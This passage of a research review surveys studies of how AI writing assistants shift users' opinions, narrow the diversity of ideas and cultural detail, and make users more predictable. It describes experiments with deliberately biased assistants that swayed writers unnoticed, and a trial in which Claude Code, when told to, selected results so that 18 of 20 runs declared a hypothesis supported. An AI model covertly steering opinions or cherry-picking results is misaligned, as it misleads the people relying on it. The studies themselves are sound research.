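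Roughly 30% of the people offered completions accepted none of them, and their opinions also shifted. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because this group was not randomly assigned. However, the most likely bias would make the effect look smaller. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing were probably less keen on testing to begin with, yet they ended up more favourable to it than the people who wrote alone.

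The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so it did not rely on their memory of what they had believed. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The completions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. People who received them shifted towards the view the completions favoured, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not shift.

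Most people who received biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. In the 2023 experiment, 30% of participants found the suggestions unbalanced when the assistant contradicted their views, compared with 10% when it agreed with them.

### Warnings and debriefings

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift. The researchers had expected people to resist the influence if they knew about it, and similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

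The experiment split 1,097 people among several conditions, so it could have missed a small reduction. But other studies have also found that warnings do little. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Some were warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, but it did not reliably change how right they felt about the conflict or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

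This suggests that a person can distrust a source and still be influenced by it. A writer who has been warned that the suggestions lean one way still doesn't know what she would have written without them, so she cannot tell how far to correct. If she has built an essay around a suggested idea, she also has her own reasons to believe it by the time she is debriefed.

People may also have a good reason to keep an opinion or a purchase after a debriefing. An argument for standardised testing can be sound even if a biased assistant offered it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book using a search engine or by talking to an AI, and could reconsider after a debriefing. Among those who had talked to an AI, the share who kept their book fell by only about 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the version of the experiment. Presumably, some of them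 wanted the book regardless of the AI's persuasion.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside the biased suggestion, which might work better because the writer would see it before developing the idea. But repeated warnings do not always help. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) made writers acknowledge a notice before they edited an AI-written paragraph and again before they chose between it and their own. Some of the notices said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. None of the notices had a reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it.

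### How writing could change a belief

One explanation is *self-persuasion*, in which people convince themselves through what they write. Williams-Ceci described three versions to Dolan. In *cognitive dissonance*, a person notices that what she has written conflicts with what she thinks, and changes her opinion to resolve the conflict. In *self-perception*, she has no firm opinion and infers one from her own words, as the nurse might after writing that she is delighted. In *biased scanning*, writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and they are still the easiest to recall when she answers the survey. Biased scanning resembles selective accessibility, Strack and Mussweiler's explanation of anchoring.

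Self-persuasion could explain why completions had more effect than a list of the same arguments, but so could other differences between the two. People read the list before writing and could skim it, whereas the completions appeared a few words at a time whenever people paused while writing.

Repeated exposure could therefore also explain the difference. Someone who often pauses sees the same side of the argument repeatedly, and it may come to seem familiar or obvious even if she never accepts a suggestion. The shift among people who accepted none supports this explanation. To test it directly, researchers could vary the number of suggestions while keeping their content the same.

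Jakesch and colleagues doubted that the assistant had simply persuaded people with good arguments, because persuasion should build up over the course of a post, while their participants leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence. This is weak evidence against persuasion, since the assistant could offer suggestions from the start and one good argument can persuade someone at once. The comparison with the list is better evidence that something besides the arguments matters.

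### Reacting to ideas instead of forming them

Another explanation is that suggestions arrive before people have worked out what they think. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and colleagues examined this with 19 participants who had written with an assistant that was either for or against social media. They replayed each participant's writing sessions on screen, including every suggestion and edit, and paused at important moments to ask what the person had been thinking.

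The interviews suggested three stages. In *attention capture*, a suggestion appears while the writer pauses to think, and she starts reading it instead. In *agreement-governed inclusion*, she asks whether she agrees with it, which is easier than asking what she thinks. Participants often accepted text that merely did not contradict their views. In *post-hoc personalisation*, she rewrites the text in her own voice or adds an example from her own life, but usually keeps the idea.

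One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong" and ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment. Rejected suggestions could still set the subject, as when two participants who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments. People generally felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but the assistant determined which ideas they were shown.

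Bhat and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Because their analysis reuses that experiment's data, it adds detail about how the earlier result came about but does not independently confirm it. Participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent time evaluating suggestions. Suggestions were on screen for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session.

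The researchers used language models to sort the suggestions and the participants' sentences into 20 topics, such as loneliness or keeping in touch with family. If a participant saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high, and the odds that it appeared in the words they wrote themselves were 1.65 times as high.

To see what these ratios mean, suppose a topic appears in 20% of essays when the writer has seen no suggestion about it. The odds are then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 3.97 gives odds of about 0.99, or a chance of about 50%. Multiplying by 1.65 gives odds of about 0.41, or a chance of about 29%. (The same starting figure serves for both calculations only to keep the example simple.)

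These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions depend on what the writer has already typed. Someone who has begun a sentence about loneliness is more likely to receive a suggestion about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because the assistants were randomly assigned. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without AI, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

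Bhat and colleagues suggest that writing reactively in this way leads to self-persuasion, because people find arguments more convincing when they have developed the arguments themselves and feel free to reject them. This could explain why opinions shifted even among people who accepted no text, since they may have put the assistant's ideas into their own words. But the topic analysis covered what people wrote, not what they believed afterwards. The explanation would have stronger support if the people who elaborated most on the assistant's ideas also changed their opinions most.

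### Do ordinary assistants have this effect?

The experiments used assistants that researchers had deliberately biased. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to find out what such a tool could do, so their results do not estimate the effect of suggestions in an email program. Without the second hidden instruction, GPT-3 tended to go along with the opinion of a writer who argued strongly. An ordinary assistant that does the same would be more likely to reinforce the writer's opinion than to reverse it.

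Ordinary AI assistants change the opinions people appear to hold. Röttger and colleagues asked 1,501 people in Britain to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating, notes or paragraph, with no instruction to favour a side. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. Readers who did not know how the paragraphs had been written judged the AI-assisted ones 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

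The writers still strictly preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. The study measured how readers saw the writers and did not measure whether the writers' own views became more extreme. But if people can persuade themselves through text they endorse, it could happen in this situation.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a change in a different direction. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them an ordinary assistant to use however they liked. Extensive use of the assistant was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to rely on it. The task may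 also explain why the two studies differ. Röttger and colleagues' models were given an opinion to express, while an assistant given only a question may produce a balanced answer.

There is less evidence about beliefs. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who had an ordinary conversation with a chatbot changed their opinions by 0.12 points more than people who read fixed statements, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbot's stated position moved by 1.2 points more, generally towards the person's side. The human result had a standard error of 0.174 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.46, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested conversation rather than completions, which appear while a person is forming a sentence.

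On present evidence, biased completions can change beliefs, and ordinary assistants can change the opinions people express in writing. It is unknown whether ordinary completions also change beliefs. Whether bias carries over into writing is also less settled than these experiments might suggest, since *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier findings on it as mixed.

The setting matters too. Participants in the 2023 experiment were paid online volunteers who spent about six minutes on the task, and nothing depended on what they wrote. People may check a letter to an employer more carefully. But someone who uses an assistant at work may see its suggestions every day for years.

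### How long the change lasts

Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, so nobody knows whether the half-point shift would last a week. The closest evidence comes from conversations in which an AI openly tries to persuade someone.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed 2,782 people for longer. The AI's effect on their opinions fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later, about 15% of the original effect. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

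A much smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), found that changes in moral judgements persisted for about two weeks. It had 53 participants, six of whom did not provide complete follow-up data.

If the half-point shift caused by completions faded at the rates in the two larger studies, about 0.2 points would remain after a month and less than 0.1 after most of a year. It could fade more slowly, because people may hold on to reasons they have put into their own words, or faster, because a short writing task is easy to forget.

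Even a shift that fades can matter if the suggestions continue. Suppose each month of use moves a person's opinion by an amount *s*, and a fraction *k* of any shift survives to the next month. The total then approaches

*s* + *ks* + *k*²*s* + … = *s*/(1 − *k*).

With *k* = 0.4, close to the one-month figure for conversations, the total levels off at about 1.7 times the first month's shift and stays there while the person keeps using the assistant. This assumes that every month has the same effect, but people might stop responding to arguments they have seen many times, or start to accept suggestions without reading them, as two of Bhat and colleagues' participants did within a single session. To find out, researchers would have to follow regular users for months and compare them with a holdout group.

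## Do suggestions narrow the range of ideas and choices?

The experiments on belief compared people's average opinions, which can stay the same even as individual opinions become more alike. For example, if an assistant leads both supporters and opponents of school exams to write that the matter is complicated, the average view they express hardly changes, but readers see a narrower range of views.

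### One person's options and a group's

An assistant can give each person more ideas while leaving the group with fewer. Suppose ten people are planning a charity event and each has two ideas that nobody else has, so the group has 20. If each then uses an assistant, keeps one of their own ideas and takes two from the same list of four suggestions, everyone has three ideas instead of two, but the group has at most 10 + 4 = 14.

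The ideas also start to overlap. There are six ways to pick two ideas from four, and only one avoids both of a colleague's picks. If everyone picks at random, any two people have a 5 in 6 chance of sharing at least one idea, whereas before they shared none. Each person sees only their own list, which has grown, so nobody would notice the overlap.

Conversely, the nurse may overlook the alternatives to accepting even if every other applicant gets a different letter. This narrowing of one person's options is harder to study because researchers can't tell from a finished text which options the writer thought of and dropped, so most experiments measure variety across a group.

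### How researchers measure diversity

The simplest measure of range is the number of distinct ideas. Meincke and colleagues used it to reanalyse an experiment in which people invented things with or without ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that in the most extreme case, a toy design task, only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it. These figures depend on how similar two ideas must be to be treated as the same.

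The other common measure avoids a cut-off. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings *u* and *v* is

(*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Researchers average this over all pairs of texts. Subtracting the average from 1 gives a diversity score.

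The average distance between pairs of ideas can be a misleading measure of diversity. Suppose a pool of ten consists of five copies of one idea and five copies of another, with a distance of 1 between the two. Of the 45 pairs, 25 are mixed and the rest have a distance of 0, so the average is 25/45 ≈ 0.56. A pool of ten different ideas that are all 0.5 apart scores lower, at 0.5, although the first pool contains only two distinct ideas. One remedy is to find the shortest set of links that connects all the ideas in a pool, known as a *minimum spanning tree*, and average the length of its nine links. This gives 1/9 ≈ 0.11 for the first pool and 0.5 for the second.

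*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) applied several such measures to five datasets of ideas from people and from GPT-3 or GPT-4. The AI ideas were less diverse in all five. Embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning, so the researchers had a language model rephrase all 400 ideas in their own dataset. Between 80% and 90% of the gap in diversity remained, which suggests that the AI ideas themselves were more alike. Similarity scores don't measure the quality of the ideas, however.

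### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one short story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

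Access to five ideas raised the stories' novelty ratings by 8.1% and their usefulness ratings by 9.0%. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its audience and how publishable it seemed. Writers who scored low on a test of verbal creativity gained the most, while the highest scorers gained little.

Access to AI ideas also made the stories more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the average of the other stories in its group on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores for stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range. Offering five ideas instead of one did little to restore variety, perhaps because all the ideas came from the same model and writers who could request five requested only 2.55 on average.

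Doshi and Hauser compare writers' use of AI ideas to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by taking an AI idea, but if everyone does, readers get a more uniform set of stories, and no single writer can prevent that by refusing one.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) summarises another early study with a similar result. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with a model trained to follow instructions produced a less diverse set of essays.

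*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the available experiments and reported the differences between groups in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). People working with AI were somewhat more creative than people working alone (*g* = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (*g* = −0.86). If diversity scores follow a bell curve, a typical AI-assisted piece is less distinctive than about 80% of unassisted ones.

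The diversity figure comes from only six experiments, including Doshi and Hauser's, in four studies with 1,017 participants in total. Their results varied greatly. When Holzner and colleagues left out the most extreme result, the effect shrank to −0.66 but remained statistically significant. It therefore seems well established that AI assistance reduced the diversity of ideas in text-based creative tasks with models of that period, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

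The effect also depends on who comes up with the ideas. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of dividing the work on the second story. In one group, ChatGPT supplied the idea, outline, draft and edits, and the students could only accept or reject them. In another, the students developed the idea and outline before ChatGPT wrote the draft. The third group worked with ChatGPT throughout.

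Students who could only accept or reject ChatGPT's work produced stories that were less varied in genre and content. Giving up the planning did not save them time, since completion times were similar in all three groups. Their change in quality from the first day to the second was also 0.43 points worse, on a seven-point scale, than that of students who collaborated throughout. The researchers told the accept-or-reject group not to contribute any ideas, which is stricter than ordinary use, but many people may work in much the same way when they are in a hurry.

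### Indian and American writers

When suggestions make people's writing more alike, they may push it toward one group's habits. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied this with 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Participants wrote in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, while the others received inline completions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which was not instructed to favour either culture.

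The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Essays from the same country also became more alike, but by a smaller amount.

Cosine similarity measures how alike two essays are but cannot show which group's writing became more like the other's, so Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians' and Americans' essays when only one group had used AI. Indians with AI wrote more like Americans without it (an effect of 0.22 standard deviations). Americans with AI also wrote more like Indians without it, but the effect was about half as large (0.12).

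The researchers also trained a simple program to guess a writer's country from the essay. It was right for 90.6% of essays written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the leave emails, which contain few obvious cultural references, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Of the 65 people who wrote these emails with AI, 36 were Indian, so always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. Better grammar did not explain the convergence, because AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

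The suggestions tended to reflect American habits unless the writer had already provided some Indian context. The first suggestion was always Christmas for festivals and pizza or sushi for food. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions. Three of the 24 without AI wrote about Christmas, as did five of the 36 with it, which is almost the same share. Sushi appeared in three essays that Indians wrote with AI and in none that they wrote without it, but that is too few to draw a conclusion.

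The descriptions changed more than the choices did. One person writing about the festival of Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with her family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used AI, wrote mostly about sweets, family gatherings and gifts. An essay on biryani written without AI mentioned the Malabar style of cooking and side dishes such as raita and date chutney, while one written with AI praised its "rich flavors and spices". Nothing in the essays written with AI is false, but a reader could learn less about India from them.

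Indian participants' vocabulary became more varied with AI, reaching the same level of variety as the Americans'. Measuring each text on its own would have shown a gain in diversity, even though a difference between the two countries had disappeared.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the test that compared 0.48 with 0.54 treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent. The essays came from 118 people, so one unusual writer affects dozens of pairs. The fall in the program's accuracy and the comparison of the two directions support the same conclusion, but they use the same essays. A larger experiment in several countries would be more convincing.

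### Why results converge

One cause of narrowing is that language models repeat likely answers. Terwiesch and colleagues asked students and models to propose new products that college students could buy for under $50. A pool of 100 ideas from the original GPT-4 had a diversity score of 0.585, compared with 0.773 for the students' ideas. A later model, o3-mini, scored only 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports a similar result from three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which each human essay added roughly two to eight times as much variety to the collection as a GPT-4 essay did.

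The way people use chatbots probably makes the repetition worse. GPT-4o's product ideas scored 0.679 when it wrote them in batches of 100, but only 0.452 when it wrote one idea in each of 100 separate sessions. Within a batch, the model can avoid repeating its earlier ideas because they are part of the text it works from. Separate sessions all start from the same point, as they do when a hundred people each ask a chatbot for one idea.

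Another cause is that many people use the same assistant. Suppose a question has ten reasonable answers and people working alone choose each of them equally often. The chance that two people give the same answer is the sum of the squared shares, or 10 × 0.1² = 10%. Now suppose half of them accept their assistant's favourite answer and the rest choose as before. The favourite's share rises to 0.5 + 0.05 = 55% and each of the others falls to 5%, so the chance of a match becomes

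0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325, or about 33%.

If people were divided equally among four assistants, each with a different favourite, the chance would be only about 14%, but it would be 33% again if all four had the same favourite. Abdulhai and colleagues cite several studies in which people's writing converged even when they used models from different companies, so a choice of brands may not provide much variety.

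Software other than language models can also make people's choices more alike. *AI and jobs* describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used software to analyse their games. The feedback improved their play but also led them towards similar opening moves.

Finally, an early example can fix the direction of a person's search for ideas. Designers call this *fixation*, and it resembles anchoring on an idea instead of a number. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories by people who could request AI ideas were about 5% more similar to those ideas than stories by people who wrote alone. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* describes research in which an AI partner inspired people to be more creative on simple tasks but made them less creative on complex ones, because they became fixated on its suggestions. The review warns against attributing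 all of these effects to one mechanism. A group's texts can become more alike because each writer got stuck on the first idea, or because each writer considered many ideas and they all chose the same one.

### Agents that use varied methods

The strongest contrary evidence comes from data analysis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues ran each agent 20 times without human involvement and compared the results with those of 20 of the 73 research teams that had analysed the same data in an earlier project.

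The agents' methods varied across the 20 runs. Claude Code fitted 1,058 statistical models, Codex fitted 359, and the human teams fitted 342. The researchers recorded 174 choices for each model, such as which countries to include, and calculated the *Jaccard similarity* of every pair of models. This is the number of choices two models share divided by the number that appear in either. The median was about 0.45 for both Claude Code and the human teams, so by this measure Claude Code's methods were about as varied as people's. The agents' estimates were also mostly close to the human ones.

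Codex was less varied. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that it matched the diversity of human teams. It fit a similar number of models, but Codex's models had a median similarity of 0.70. Both agents also used a narrower range of countries than people did. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. The agents' models resembled each other (0.55) more than they resembled the human teams' models (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex).

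Variety among Claude Code's models does not necessarily mean that its runs differed. Each run fitted about 53 models, many of them to check its main result, so two models picked from different runs would usually differ even if every run had fitted the same 53. By default, Claude Code's main model also included the number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving as two separate factors, which none of the 342 human models did.

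This may explain how the results fit with the Anthropic trial, in which the agent nearly always chose the same options when it had no assigned lean. An agent can try many methods and still recommend the same one each time. A researcher who reads the whole output would see more alternatives than most human teams provide, but one who reads only the headline result would see only the default. The experiment can't show which happens in practice, because no researchers were using the agents.

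### Restoring variety

Terwiesch and colleagues also tried to make AI ideas more diverse. The table compares pools of 100 ideas from different sources with the students' ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
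| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| Existing ideas that an AI made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

The personas were short descriptions of people, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Together with pooling, they raised the score almost to the students' level. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of the revised products had the same gimmick, such as a scent.

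Newer models accounted for much of the pooled result. GPT-4 Turbo alone scored 0.756, so adding models from three other companies gained very little over the best single model. Progress was uneven, though, since o3-mini came out later and did much worse. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and the output of current ones may be more or less varied.

Generating more ideas also brought the AI's ideas closer to the students' ideas. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. The distance for the most isolated student idea fell only from 0.762 to 0.711, so the model still did not come close to some student ideas.

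These remedies suit a company that can collect ideas from several models for a brainstorming session. They are harder to apply to thousands of strangers who each ask for one suggestion, because none of them sees what the others received. The assistant's maker would have to vary the suggestions between users. The study measured what models produce and did not test whether more varied suggestions lead people to make more varied choices.

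### False consensus

Like the ministry's two analysts, people who use the same assistant may agree without providing much independent evidence. A formula gives the size of the loss. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging their estimates then reduces error only as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates would. Ten people with unrelated errors count as ten. If a shared assistant raises the correlation to 0.5 (an invented figure), they count as 10/5.5 ≈ 1.8. A manager who hears the same forecast from ten members of staff may think she has ten opinions when she has fewer than two.

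One person can create the same illusion by asking a chatbot the same question again in a new window. A matching answer seems to confirm the first, but the low diversity of GPT-4o's output across separate sessions shows that a model can repeat an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct.

In research, the risk of narrowing ideas depends on how many people use the same tool. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. Only 20% regularly used coding agents, but 86% of those used Claude Code, or about 17% of all respondents. The survey probably overstates Claude Code's share, because Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered access to Claude accounts. Among respondents in economics, 39% already used agents.

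If those agents tend to leave out the same countries, their users' studies will too. If immigration affects attitudes differently in Eastern Europe, for example, and the agents omit countries there, twenty separate papers could agree with one another and all miss the difference. A reader who took each paper as further evidence would become more confident with each one. The human teams disagreed more about which countries to include, which would have made the problem easier to spot.

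### When less variety is better

Variety is worth protecting when the differences contain information, as the details about Diwali did, or when nobody yet knows which option is best. Nobody loses anything of value when a spellchecker leads everyone to spell "accommodate" the same way, or when new accounts have strong security by default, provided that people who need something else can change the setting.

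It also matters whether the goal is a good average result or a single excellent one. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* makes this distinction for companies and suggests that AI help may be valuable for raising the average quality of routine creative work. A shop that answers a thousand complaints a day benefits if every reply is decent, even if the replies all sound alike. But a company looking for a new product needs one excellent idea and can discard the rest.

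An assistant's suggestions can improve the average idea while making the best one worse. Suppose the quality of unaided ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten such ideas will score about 1.54 on average. If an assistant raises the average to 0.5 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.6, the best of ten will score about 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.54 = 1.42. Nearly everyone's idea has improved, but a company that develops only the best one ends up with a slightly worse product.

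The gain in quality can outweigh the loss of variety. In Terwiesch and colleagues' study, potential customers found the AI's ideas more appealing on average than the students' ideas, and an AI idea was seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%. Student ideas that were very different from anything the AI had proposed tended to be less appealing, so some of the missing variety was products that few people wanted. However, people and AI produced the same number of ideas that were both appealing and novel.

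Alizadeh and colleagues argue that data analysis should use a variety of defensible methods, to show how far the answer depends on the method, but a single rule, fixed in advance, for turning the results into a conclusion. When they instructed Claude Code to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but the number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. Without a fixed rule, a wide range of analyses gives an agent, or the person instructing it, more results to pick from.

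## Do users become more predictable, and can training reward that?

An assistant's predictions can improve because its model has learned more about the user, or because the user has changed to fit the predictions. Suppose a manager accepts 60% of her meeting invitations. An assistant that always predicts "yes" is right 60% of the time. If the assistant then starts offering a ready-made acceptance that she can send with one tap, and she begins to accept 90% of invitations, the same prediction is right 90% of the time.

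Her choices have also become less uncertain. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for the toss of a fair coin. If she says yes with probability *p*, the entropy of her answer is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

which is 0.97 bits when *p* is 0.6 and 0.47 bits when *p* is 0.9. About half of the uncertainty has gone, although the system has learned nothing about which meetings she wants to attend. A company that looked only at accuracy would conclude that its model had improved.

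Withholding the ready-made reply from some invitations would show whether it was causing the extra acceptances. If the user still accepted 90% of those invitations, her habits or wishes might have changed, or her meetings might have become more useful.

Users can become more predictable in three ways. They can accept whatever the assistant predicts, they can learn to phrase requests to suit the assistant, or the developer can train the model with a reward for changing users. Researchers have studied acceptance and phrasing in real people, but nearly all experiments on such training used simulated users.

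### Accepting the predicted word

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, tested whether word suggestions on a phone keyboard change what people write. They asked 109 people to caption 12 photographs each. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the photographs, never showed any for another four, and showed suggestions for the remaining four only when its language model's confidence passed a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that suggestions would appear about half the time.

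A word counted as predictable if it would have been among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. The test covered every caption, including those written without suggestions, so it measures the text and not how people typed it. The table shows the average number of words per caption.

| Suggestions | Predictable words | Unpredictable words | Total words | Share predictable |
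|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.93 | 6.69 | 14.62 | 55% |
| Only when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 13.36 | 57% |
| Always | 8.31 | 5.55 | 13.86 | 61% |

The keyboard used the same model throughout, but it could predict a larger share of people's words when they saw its suggestions.

The share of predictable words rose mainly because people left out unpredictable ones. With constant suggestions, they wrote 1.14 fewer unpredictable words per caption (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60). They also wrote 0.38 more predictable words, but that increase could be due to chance.

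Arnold and colleagues suggest two explanations. A writer may replace an unusual word with a suggested one, such as "hitter" with "man". She may also skip a word. If she is about to type "green tennis court" and the keyboard offers "tennis", she may accept it and leave out "green". Of the captions written without suggestions, 69% had at least one place where the keyboard would have offered the word after the next one. "Red" and "white" were among the unpredictable words that writers were most often at risk of skipping. Captions written with constant suggestions also had about 0.3 fewer adjectives, though the researchers looked for this only after seeing their main results.

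Saving effort does not fully explain the difference. People wrote their longest captions without suggestions, when they had to type every letter. If they had only wanted to save taps, those captions would have been their shortest.

Suggestions reduced the number of unpredictable words by 1.14. Showing them about half as often recovered only 0.28 of those words, and that difference could be due to chance. A suggestion that appears suddenly may attract more attention than one that is always visible, which could offset some of the benefit of showing fewer.

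People liked the suggestions. When asked which keyboard had most helped them to be accurate, specific and fast, participants chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times, the one with only high-confidence suggestions 101 times and the one without suggestions 20 times. Suggestions also prevented errors, since 59% of the captions with typos were among the third that people wrote without suggestions.

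The experiment used a small model trained on image captions, and Arnold and colleagues do not claim that commercial keyboards have effects of the same size. They also refined their analysis after seeing the first results. Current assistants suggest whole phrases with a richer vocabulary, so text written with them is not necessarily plainer. Indian participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study used more varied words with AI (see the previous section), but a model can still easily predict text it suggested, even when the vocabulary is varied.

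### Learning how to ask

People also adapt to an assistant by changing how they talk to it. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues studied this at Apple in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023), using six months of voice assistant logs from 5,000 smartphone users in the United States. They treated people who had not used the assistant in the first 60 days as new users.

To measure how unusual a request was, the researchers used *perplexity*. If a language model gives a request of *n* words the probability *P*, its perplexity is

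*P*^(−1/*n*).

A perplexity of 10 means that each word was, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a random pick from ten equally likely words. "What is the weather" scored 3.3, while "How many inches of snow are we supposed to get" scored 20.4.

In their first month, new users' requests had a perplexity about 30% higher than those of existing users. The gap closed over the following months. It may have closed through *adaptation*, in which people learn which phrases work and repeat them. It may also have closed through *drop-out*, in which people with unusual requests get poor answers and leave. Requests from new users who stayed had an average perplexity of 7.5, compared with 10.6 for requests from those who soon stopped.

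Drop-out alone can lower average perplexity considerably. If half of a group of new users had a perplexity of 7.5 and half had 10.6 (the equal shares are invented), the average would be 9.05. If the second half then left, the average would fall by 17%, to 7.5, even though no one's writing had changed. Xiu and colleagues consider both explanations plausible, but their results do not show how much each contributed.

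There is better evidence that an unhelpful response makes people less likely to use the assistant again over the next few days. Reviewers judged one response for each of about 14,000 users, and researchers compared people who had received a helpful response with similar people who had not. The difference in their likelihood of returning peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about 24 hours and was no longer significant after about a week.

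This also distorts measures of quality. If 60% of users are satisfied, but dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to come back, a survey of the remaining users would show 68% satisfaction. The assistant was also nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful answer to a high-perplexity request, so its success rate would rise as users simplified their requests or left, even if Apple didn't improve it.

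### Do chatbots have the same effect?

Voice assistants in 2021 understood a limited range of requests, so users had a reason to simplify theirs. Modern chatbots can handle nearly any wording. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were more indirect, more fragmentary and less polite. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving the system to infer it.

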